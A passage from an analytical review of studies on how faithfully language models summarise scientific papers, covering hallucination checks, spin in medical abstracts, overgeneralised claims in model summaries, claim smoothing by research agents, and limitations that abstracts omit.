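In their main study, Liu and colleagues compared the same five models with human writers on five collections in which each source already had a human summary. Of the two scientific collections, SciNews pairs research papers with news articles for the general public, and VISTA pairs recorded conference talks with the abstracts of the papers presented. The other three contain Chinese novels, sets of news reports and European Union laws.

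The raters were the 167 candidates, out of 787 recruited online, whose scores on a set of practice summaries matched an expert's. For each source, three raters saw the human summary and the five machine summaries in random order, without knowing where any came from. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six. The ratings cover 1,820 sources, including 300 from SciNews and 300 from VISTA.

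Raters ranked the human summary above each model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Readers who judge a summary by how well it reads would therefore tend to prefer these models' summaries, even though they were less informative and faithful. Raters could consult outside references for general knowledge, so their "faithfulness" scores partly reflect factual accuracy.

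Models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also paid people to write new ones without AI. On 24 SciNews papers, the human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.37 points with the original summaries to 0.45 with the new ones. On 24 VISTA talks, it grew from 0.29 to 0.32. The lead also widened on the three collections outside science.

When the five models acted as judges, the human lead in faithfulness on SciNews rose from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third. This may be because models handle details less accurately in long texts, although model judges may also be less reliable on long papers.

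Liu and colleagues then ran FActScore and three similar methods on all 4,188 SciNews papers and 1,859 VISTA talks, as well as the other collections. With both the source and web pages as evidence, human summaries scored higher than the models' by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. With the source alone, the average scores on the scientific collections were:

| | Human | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
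|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.721 |

On VISTA, people stay ahead, as they do on all three non-scientific collections. On SciNews, they fall behind every model.

This happens because news writers add background that isn't in the paper. A reporter covering the lomavine trial would probably mention that migraine affects about one person in seven. A check against the paper alone would reject that statement, but a check that includes the web would accept it. The models stayed closer to the papers, so the stricter check lowered their scores less. VISTA's human summaries are authors' abstracts, which have little room for background, and the ranking there hardly depends on which evidence is used for checking.

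In SciNews, the models did better than people on the source-only check, which measures faithfulness, but worse on the check with the web, which comes closer to measuring factuality. The source-only ranking is more useful for someone who will take every sentence as a finding of the paper.

The web check also calls for caution because the human summaries in SciNews are published news articles, so a search could return the article itself as evidence for its own claims. GPT-5.4 split and checked the claims for all four methods, which makes the methods less independent than they look. It was also one of the models being tested, so it was checking its own summaries.

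The models could have scored around 0.75 without inventing a quarter of what they wrote, because correct statements could also count as unsupported. The SciNews prompt asked for explanations of technical terms, and papers for specialists often don't contain these explanations. The VISTA prompt asked the models to use the speaker's slides as well as the transcript, but the checkers had only the transcript. A correct number from a slide would count as unsupported unless the speaker had also read it out.

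### Background from outside the paper

The same problem explains why the panel in the oncology study rejected 40.6% of the claims in lay summaries written by people, over four times the rate for the models. Stenzl and colleagues checked 121 of these summaries, all of cancer papers in the journal eLife and the PLOS journals.

The gap doesn't show that people invent more, because the panel saw only each paper's title and abstract and would have rejected any background or details that a writer took from the body of the paper. The study also compares lay summaries of one group of papers with technical summaries of another. Stenzl and colleagues themselves attribute much of the gap to context that the writers added for lay readers.

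Background that a model adds to a summary may be false. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked such additions separately in plain-language summaries of abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. It divided the claims in each summary into simplifications, which restate the abstract, and explanations, which add to it. GPT-5.2 checked simplifications against the abstract and explanations against five passages from PubMed, and three medical annotators validated its verdicts.

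For all five models, the sources supported a smaller share of both simplifications and explanations when the prompt included a profile of the reader, such as their health knowledge and interests. With the profile, the share of GPT-5.2's simplifications that the abstract supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2%, and the share of its explanations that the PubMed passages supported fell from an already lower 64.2% to 50.9%. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, these shares fell from 91.9% to 86.5% and from 59.6% to 45.6%.

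Five passages can easily omit a true fact, so this doesn't mean that half of the explanations were false. The decline is more informative than the level, because plain and personalised summaries went through the same check. Some of the decline could still come from personalised summaries explaining more unusual things, which five passages are less likely to support.

Chan and colleagues had fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries, then three that GPT-5.2 wrote for them after they had asked it questions. Readers scored higher on comprehension with the personalised summaries, averaging 9.83 against 9.03. They also rated them as more faithful, at 4.28 out of 5 against 4.05, but these ratings were based on impressions rather than a comparison with the evidence. Comprehension fell by more than a point for five people, and some of the conversations in this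 group had drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

### A press team's trial of ChatGPT

The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science* and its sister journals, writes short summaries of new papers for reporters every week. The team tested ChatGPT on this work. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, concluded that ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, did not meet the team's standards.

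The conclusion appeared in September 2025, but the trial started around December 2023, ran for a year and covered about 64 papers, according to Abigail Eisenstadt, who led it and discussed it in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Eisenstadt recalled the models as "all 4.0, I believe", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, partway through the trial. The team used none of the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the trial is weak evidence about the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026.

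Each week, the writers chose papers they had already covered, and a colleague ran them through ChatGPT with three prompts. One prompt followed the team's own outline for a press summary. The only change to the prompts during the test was a request to stop writing "groundbreaking". The writers then scored the summaries on how compelling they were and how well they would fit into the press package. The average scores were between 2 and 3 out of 5.

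The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own, which could have biased them against ChatGPT. Eisenstadt defended this choice in an interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025). Only someone who already knows a study will notice that a summary has left out the sample size or that the subjects were mice. The scores also combine style with accuracy, so the trial doesn't yield an error rate.

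ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a paper that reported a correlation between higher body mass index (BMI) in childhood and schizophrenia, which went away in adulthood. The headline presents the correlation as causal and treats higher BMI as obesity. Eisenstadt doubted that an editor who hadn't read the paper would catch these errors. One summary was so inaccurate that a colleague asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper. When the team asked for one summary of two related studies, ChatGPT could focus on only one of them.

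ChatGPT did better with review articles. Eisenstadt says this is because a review already contains an interpretation of the research, so the model only has to restate it. A review also states more of the connections that a model might otherwise have to guess.

### Prompts and second checks

A better prompt is the easiest remedy to try for invented statements, but some of the evidence for it measures something else. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tested seven prompts with six open models on eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. One prompt was the plain "Summarise", two gave fuller instructions, and four repeated one or two sentences from the abstract, chosen either by a program for their importance or at random.

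Jaaouine and King measured how similar each of the 336 summaries was to the abstract, using ROUGE, BERTScore and other scores, and took similarity as a stand-in for the absence of hallucination. Nobody checked the summaries for false statements. Average similarity was 0.545 with the plain prompt, 0.632 when the prompt repeated two important sentences and 0.680 when it repeated two random ones. Surprisingly, repeating random sentences also brought the summaries closer to the two important sentences than repeating the important sentences did (0.502 against 0.411).

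One possible explanation is that repetition led the models to copy more of the abstract. A complete copy would get a near-perfect score without summarising anything. *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), a report from NSPDI, a University of Virginia institute, also notes that several common scores rank verbatim copying above better summaries. The pilot therefore shows that repeating sentences makes the output more like the abstract, but it can't show that the output contains fewer false statements, which these scores barely measure.

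Zorcic and colleagues checked the accuracy of summaries of 96 trials. They compared the prompt "Summarize this abstract" with a detailed one that listed what to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract didn't report. With the detailed prompt, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 85.4% for sample size, from 59.7% to 92.2% for blinding and from 84.4% to 92.7% for the primary outcome.

These are large gains, but a detail counted as accurate only if it was both present and correct, so leaving out the sample size counted as an inaccuracy. A prompt that asks for the sample size would fix that omission without reducing invention. The gains were largest for details that a short summary might skip, which suggests that most of the improvement came from fewer omissions. Four of the 96 summaries contained information that wasn't in the abstract, but Zorcic and colleagues don't give separate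 figures for the two prompts, so it's unclear whether the detailed one reduced invention.

In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues took 24 sources from each of their five collections and had people rate summaries that the models wrote under different instructions. With a one-sentence instruction, raters judged the human summary more faithful 74% of the time. This fell to 68% with the detailed prompt from the main study, and to 65% when the models first had to list the most important claims and find evidence for each.

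They also tested a second pass, in which each model checked its own draft against the source for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, then revised it. The human summary then won 64% of the time, down from 68% without the check. Every change was in the hoped-for direction, but with 120 sources, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Only 48 of the sources were scientific, and a win rate doesn't measure how many false statements remain.

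Liu and colleagues suggest that, when revising, the models dropped claims they were unsure of. Their other ratings don't fit this explanation very well. The human win rate on conciseness rose from 49% to 56% after the check, so raters apparently found the revised summaries wordier, and the models did no worse on informativeness. The models may have added qualifications or missing points instead of cutting. In the earlier PERCS test, where GPT-4o revised its own medical summaries, the automatic faithfulness score fell slightly. The two tests give little reason to expect much from having a model revise its own summaries.

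Even a good checker will reject some true claims. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker removes six of the false claims and nine of the 90 true ones. Four of the remaining 85 claims are false, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to under 5%. But the summaries have also lost a tenth of their correct claims, and these may well be the unusual ones that a reader most needed.

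Using a separate checker keeps a model from approving its own mistakes. The editors of the newsletter Trial Files have a clinician compare every summary with its abstract before publication, which is practical for three trials every two weeks but not for 300,000 papers. Stenzl and colleagues propose that a panel of models do the checking and that the software mark doubtful claims instead of deleting them. This would keep true claims that the panel wrongly doubts, but readers would have to open the paper to identify them.

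## Overstated results

A summary can overstate a result without inventing any facts. Two sentences in the lomavine summary do this. "The drug works best in patients with aura" repeats an overstatement in the abstract, which omits the full paper's caveat that this finding was exploratory. "Lomavine prevents migraine" is the model's own overstatement, since the abstract reports only a difference of 0.9 days a month. A model that reads the full paper could correct the first overstatement because it would see the caveat. There is less reason to expect that reading the full paper would stop a model from adding overstatements of its own.

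### Abstracts compared with the rest of the paper

Chatbots may have access only to a paper's abstract because the full text is behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether this could give them too strong an impression of the findings. Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the full text of papers from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. Thelwall prompted the model to name each paper's main result and then rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. About 14,000 papers had all three sections and received all three ratings.

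In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the social sciences and the humanities, the three ratings were similar. In some journals, the claim was stronger in the conclusions than in the abstract. Services that give a model only selected parts of a paper can miss the section where authors tend to be most cautious. Semantic Scholar's one-sentence summaries, for example, typically draw on the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but not the discussion.

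The study covers one model and one publisher, and does not compare the model's ratings with human ones. Thelwall argues that this comparison is unnecessary because the question is how a model, rather than a person, reads the sections. That is fair, but other models may read them differently. GPT-OSS 120B also rated all three sections in one reply with access to the whole paper, so it may have rated discussions lower partly because discussions are usually cautious. The experiment also did not test whether summaries written from abstracts are more confident.

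An abstract can be strongly worded without overstating the results, because, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out, the strength of a claim is a separate question from how well it is supported. An abstract has no room for the rival explanations that a discussion can cover, so some difference in tone is to be expected even when the authors are careful.

Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts and found that they fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%, after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with researchers polishing their text with models that remove hedges. But the trend may partly predate these models, since Thelwall cites a count of papers in *Science* that found hedging declined between 1997 and 2021. If models are contributing,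 a model that summarises a recent abstract may be working from a text that another model has already made less cautious.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Misleading abstracts are easier to identify in clinical trials, because researchers choose in advance the main measure by which they will judge the treatment, called the primary outcome. Readers can compare the abstract's wording with the result for that outcome. Medical researchers call it *spin* when an abstract presents a treatment as a success even though it had no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome (none that stands out clearly from chance). Common forms include emphasising a subgroup that did better instead of the primary outcome, and calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

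Spin is common. A 2017 review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, collected five estimates of how often it appears in the abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes, and the median was 60.5%. Later counts vary by field. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials (53%), and *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 (35%). The results probably differ partly because the teams counted different things.

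Full papers also contain spin. In the 2017 review, the median prevalence of spin in main texts was 60.3%, almost the same as in abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts and in 67% of the main texts. The higher figure for main texts is not surprising, because they have more sections where spin can appear. Fewer main texts than abstracts had spin in every section (19% against 28%). A model that reads the full paper gets more of the actual results, but often also a conclusion that overstates them.

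In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pass on spin. They used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had failed on its primary outcome. Researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin for an earlier study. In one pair, the original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, and the rewritten version that it was "not more effective". Both versions describe the same trial, so ideally a reader would rate the treatment about the same after reading either.

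Twenty-two models rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In the earlier study, the difference among clinicians and cancer researchers was 0.71 points. When asked whether abstracts contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right for 97% of them, but spin still shifted its ratings more than the experts'.

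The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them rated the treatments again from these summaries alone. The gap was still 2.5 to 4.3 points, depending on which model did the rating. The summaries had clearly kept the spin, though Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had made it worse. No people rated the summaries, which is a weakness because spin had affected the models' ratings more than people's.

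The gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 when the prompt told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. This was a test of ratings, so it is unclear how much the same step would improve a summary. A second test used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with the spin removed by GPT-4o instead of human experts. The initial gap was smaller, at 1.99, and the two-step prompt helped less. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

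A model can sometimes correct a flattering conclusion if it is also given the numbers. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. GPT-o1, the best of them, was right 92% of the time when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when given the title and whole abstract.

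GPT-o1 judged ten failed trials to be successes until it had the whole abstract. In six of them, the conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome, and in another they reported an improvement in a subgroup, much like the lomavine aura result. In two more, the conclusions correctly stated which treatment was better, but GPT-o1 misidentified which one was new, so these errors were not really due to spin. The evidence that corrected GPT-o1 was only a few sentences away in the abstract. A direct question about the primary outcome makes a model look at that evidence, but a request for a summary may not.

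### Claims that models broaden

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined what models add to the texts they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Of the 200 abstracts, half came from leading medical journals and half from leading journals covering several sciences or psychology. Two experts then checked the originals and the summaries for three kinds of broad claim:

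- *Generic claims* describe a whole category of people or things without saying how many. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.
- *Present-tense claims* turn what happened in a study into something that happens in general. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
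- *Action-guiding claims* tell people what to do. One abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients with existing heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach", particularly for men.

A text with at least one such claim counted as having a generalised conclusion. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were summaries, recoded 100 of the texts, and agreement was good (κ between 0.79 and 0.95).

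The main score is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the number of originals with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, a difference of 45 points. ChatGPT-4o added a generalised conclusion when summarising 48 abstracts and dropped one when summarising three. The 48 are 60% of the 80 abstracts that had no generalised conclusion.

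The table shows how many summaries of the same medical abstracts, out of 100, had a generalised conclusion. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
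| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The Claude models did best as a group, and none showed a statistically significant difference from the abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries still had twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, only one fewer than those of ChatGPT-4.5, whose increase Peters and Chin-Yee count as significant. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to be worse, and Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions.

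### Temperature, accuracy prompts and full articles

For 400 summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee set the temperature to 0, so that the model nearly always chose the most probable word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a setting that many people assume ChatGPT uses. One possible reason is that, with the abstract in the prompt, the most probable next word is often the one used in the abstract. Most people can't lower the temperature themselves, because chatbot websites rarely offer the setting.

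A prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired, roughly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. For DeepSeek, the odds were 46/54, or 0.85, with the plain request and 87/13, or 6.7, with the accuracy prompt, so its odds ratio was nearly 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved slightly. A prompt that told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

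Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the accuracy prompt backfired for the same reason that trying not to think of a pink elephant does. Another possibility is that the prompt led the models to write longer summaries. One broad claim is enough for a summary to count as overstated, and longer summaries have more chances to include one. Either way, "be accurate" is a vague instruction that does not mention verb tense, the patients studied or the length of the trial.

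GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote the 600 summaries of full articles from 100 reports of clinical studies. Experts had already summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely to contain a generalised conclusion than the expert summaries (odds ratio 4.85) or the articles (odds ratio 6.72). The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain one.

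The full text therefore did not prevent the problem. The study can't show whether it reduced the problem, because the full articles and the abstracts came from different sets of papers. The prompts also differed slightly, since the one for the articles included a request for a title to match the expert summaries.

The models' odds of writing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds, which does not make them almost five times as likely to write one. If 30% of expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion, for instance, the same odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many. People who write about science also broaden claims. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, for example, reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify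 findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts left out Llama and used only the 600 summaries of full articles.

*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because specialists write it for other specialists. The models' prompts, by contrast, did not specify an audience. University press releases promoting a discovery might have compared less well with the models' summaries.

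### Wording and evidence

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study detects changes in wording but doesn't assess whether the broader claim is justified. An abstract is one of the most tightly restricted parts of a paper, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. Scientists generalise far more freely in their discussion sections. On this view, many of the supposed errors are interpretation that a summary is meant to provide.

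Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this in their paper. They say that broad claims can be justified and useful, and that they did not judge whether these were. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text. The text's authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters also told Live Science that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until it turns out to have changed the meaning of the research.

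The reply is right about faithfulness, since a summary should not attribute to authors a claim they did not make. But the score treats very different changes alike. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in the coffee summary is minor. The dulaglutide summary omitted the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, and added the word "safe". These changes could affect what a doctor prescribes.

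Verb tense seems to largely decide the score in this study. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the four older models, and under every prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a claim equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, so a summary can exaggerate a result without being counted if it stays in the past tense. For example, "Lomavine greatly reduced migraine" would not be counted, although it exaggerates a benefit of less than a day a month.

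Journal style matters for the same reason. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense, and only 20 of their 100 abstracts had a generalised conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from other journals. The count for the other journals could therefore rise by at most 12. GPT-4 Turbo's plain summaries raised it to 91, and the other three older models left it unchanged or lowered it. As a result, most of the evidence that models broaden claims comes from medicine, and the newer models summarised only medical texts.

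Whether this wording matters depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion came in a generic version ("Statins reduce the risk of..."), a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each one applied and how credible it was, both on five-point scales. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the questions, 50 times each.

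People thought generic versions applied more widely than past-tense ones, by 0.36 points on average, and more widely than hedged ones, by 0.30, so wording changes how people understand a finding, though not enormously. Experts in the relevant fields read generic claims more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points for psychologists and 0.48 for biomedical researchers. Scientists may therefore write generic sentences with limits in mind that lay readers won't assume.

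By contrast, the models rated generic claims as more widely applicable than laypeople did (by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek) and as more credible (by 1.05 and 0.69 points). When asked for the best way to report a moderate, statistically significant effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. Only 6% of the people who gave an answer chose it, and most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's, so ChatGPT-5's result does not hold for all models.

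These ratings were of single sentences without the papers around them, and 50 runs of one model are not like 50 different people. Still, the results bear on Peters and Chin-Yee's proposal that developers make their models summarise results in the past tense. Laypeople rated past-tense claims as only somewhat narrower than generic ones. Changing the tense would improve a model's score more than a lay reader's understanding. Stating which patients were studied and how long the trial lasted would probably help readers more.

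### Why models might broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the habit comes partly from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters prefer confident answers that seem useful to everyone, the model may learn to leave out details such as "in this trial" and "over 26 weeks". This is plausible, and it fits the reasons ChatGPT-5 gave in the later study, which were that the generic wording was confident and the easiest for non-experts to use. However, a model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

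There is little direct evidence that training models on ratings of their answers makes them broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, broadened fewer claims than most of the other new models. They take this as a sign that a less finished model has had less of this training. But a preview may still have had plenty of it, and Claude models, which also learn from such ratings, did better than most. A proper test would compare the same model before and after this stage of training.

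Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives another explanation, that models pick up the habit from their training texts. Scientists often generalise from a Western sample to everyone, for example. The 88 science abstracts with generalised conclusions show how common this language would be in a model's training data. Training texts could explain why models write this way in general, but not why ChatGPT-4o does it so much more than Claude, since both presumably learned from a lot of scientific writing. Both explanations could be true, but differences in later training more likely explain the differences between models.

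### Newer models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date, and no full repeat on 2026 models seems to exist. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's paper about it, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, this is only an anecdote. Two larger studies from late 2026 tested newer models on related tasks, and both found plenty of overstatement.

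In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models whether particular research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which Zyskind kept out of the models' search results. The models often presented an older paper as having answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of 43 such claims were wrong. For example, GPT-6 Sol cited a paper on privacy decisions as substantial prior work on predicting what people will reveal in conversation. That paper had tested other settings and used far more of each person's history.

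When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They could recognise a paper's limits when that was their only task, but went beyond them when writing an answer. This result is more encouraging than those of the earlier tests in which models revised their own summaries. The models may have done better here because each check covered a narrow question about one paper.

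*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied long reports that draw on many documents. Its method partly meets Grawitch's objection, because it compares claims with evidence and not just with wording. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A model judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (fits the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the overstatement is serious enough to matter.

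On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more for overstatement, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In one of the worst cases, a report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training models on data held in different places, when the evidence showed only that it helps. Claude was no longer ahead of OpenAI's models, but this task is too different from summarizing single papers to show that the order has changed there too.

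The exact shares are uncertain. A person who scored a sample of the claims gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored in that range. Two human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other (κ = 0.62).

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and they relied on extracts from search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models write the reports again with the full documents in the prompt, with instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, for 61 questions.

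| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Providing full documents alone made a modest difference, in line with the 2025 finding that models still broadened claims when they had the whole article. Instructions alone helped Sonnet more than Luna. Combining the two removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both models, probably because an instruction to respect the evidence does little without the evidence in front of the model. The resulting reports were longer than the originals, and their conclusions mostly kept the same message but dropped the absolute wording and added the conditions given in the documents.

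## Dropped limitations and missing detail

A summary can also make a study look stronger than it is by leaving things out. The lomavine paper says in its discussion that twelve weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. Suppose the drug also gave people a dry mouth, so many of them guessed that they weren't on the placebo, and this affected how many migraine days they reported. The paper doesn't mention this second problem.

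A limitation can disappear at three points, and the full text reliably helps at only one of them.

| Where the limitation disappears | Example | Would the full text help? |
|---|---|---|
| The authors never state it | Patients could guess which pill they had | Only if the model works it out for itself |
| The abstract leaves it out | Twelve weeks is too short to show a lasting benefit | Yes, because the model can now read the warning |
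| The model cuts it | The model reads the warning but doesn't include it | No, because the model already had it |

### Limitations that authors never state

ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, examined 300 biomedical papers that appeared in 30 journals in 2007. In 81 of them (27%), the authors acknowledged no limitations at all. The other 219 papers gave a median of three. Papers with industry support acknowledged fewer than the rest, by about 0.65 after adjustment for study type, size and journal. These counts don't show whether the authors picked the limitations that mattered most, so the real gap is probably larger.

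An earlier survey by John Ioannidis put the share of papers that mention any limitation at only 17%. ter Riet and colleagues think this is too low, because Ioannidis used an automated text search that probably missed many limitations. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a plan for a survey of leading US medical journals, lists ten forms that limitations take. Some authors write only about "bias" or "weakness", and others give reasons for caution without using any of these words, so a text search can easily miss them.

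Full papers can also lack information about harm, which a summariser then can't recover from the text. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% didn't say whether any patients had withdrawn because of adverse events.

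### What abstracts leave out

Only 16 of the 300 abstracts that ter Riet and colleagues examined (5.3%) mentioned a limitation, compared with nearly three in four of the full texts. A model given only the abstracts could therefore have reported a stated limitation for far fewer papers than a model given the full texts. This is one of the strongest arguments for full-text input, though the papers are almost twenty years old and practice may have improved. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* advises authors to add a sentence on the one or two main limitations to the abstract, and ter Riet and colleagues gave limitations a separate heading in their own abstract.

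Giving a model only the abstract and conclusions would be a poor substitute for giving it the full paper. In 183 of the 219 papers that acknowledged limitations, those limitations did not temper the conclusions.

Abstracts often omit harms too. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined a random sample of 363 trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. The main text of 243 trial reports mentioned some harm, but only 130 of their abstracts (53.5%) mentioned any. Even when the harm was statistically significant, 13 of 54 abstracts left it out. Many of the abstracts that mentioned harm gave no numbers and used a phrase such as "there were no differences in adverse events".

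Harms are still among the items that trial abstracts report poorly, at least in the ten nursing journals covered by *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*. Abstracts report main outcomes better. In a small study of 20 trials from general medical journals, Peacock, Peters and Peacock found that 19 abstracts stated the primary outcome correctly (*How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*). A model working from abstracts will therefore usually have correct information about a trial's main outcome, but it will often lack information about harms.

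### Abstracts that disagree with their papers

An abstract can also contain information that is wrong or has no source in the paper. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, checked 44 papers from each of six general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called an abstract deficient if it gave data that differed from the body of the paper or did not appear there. Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient, and the share in each journal ranged from 18% to 68%.

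Many of the faults were trivial, such as an abstract that described "42 consecutive patients" when there had been 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Others were serious. One abstract reported 15-year survival as 48% when the text gave 58%. Pitkin and colleagues did not test whether abstracts left out important information, so their 39% is not an omission rate.

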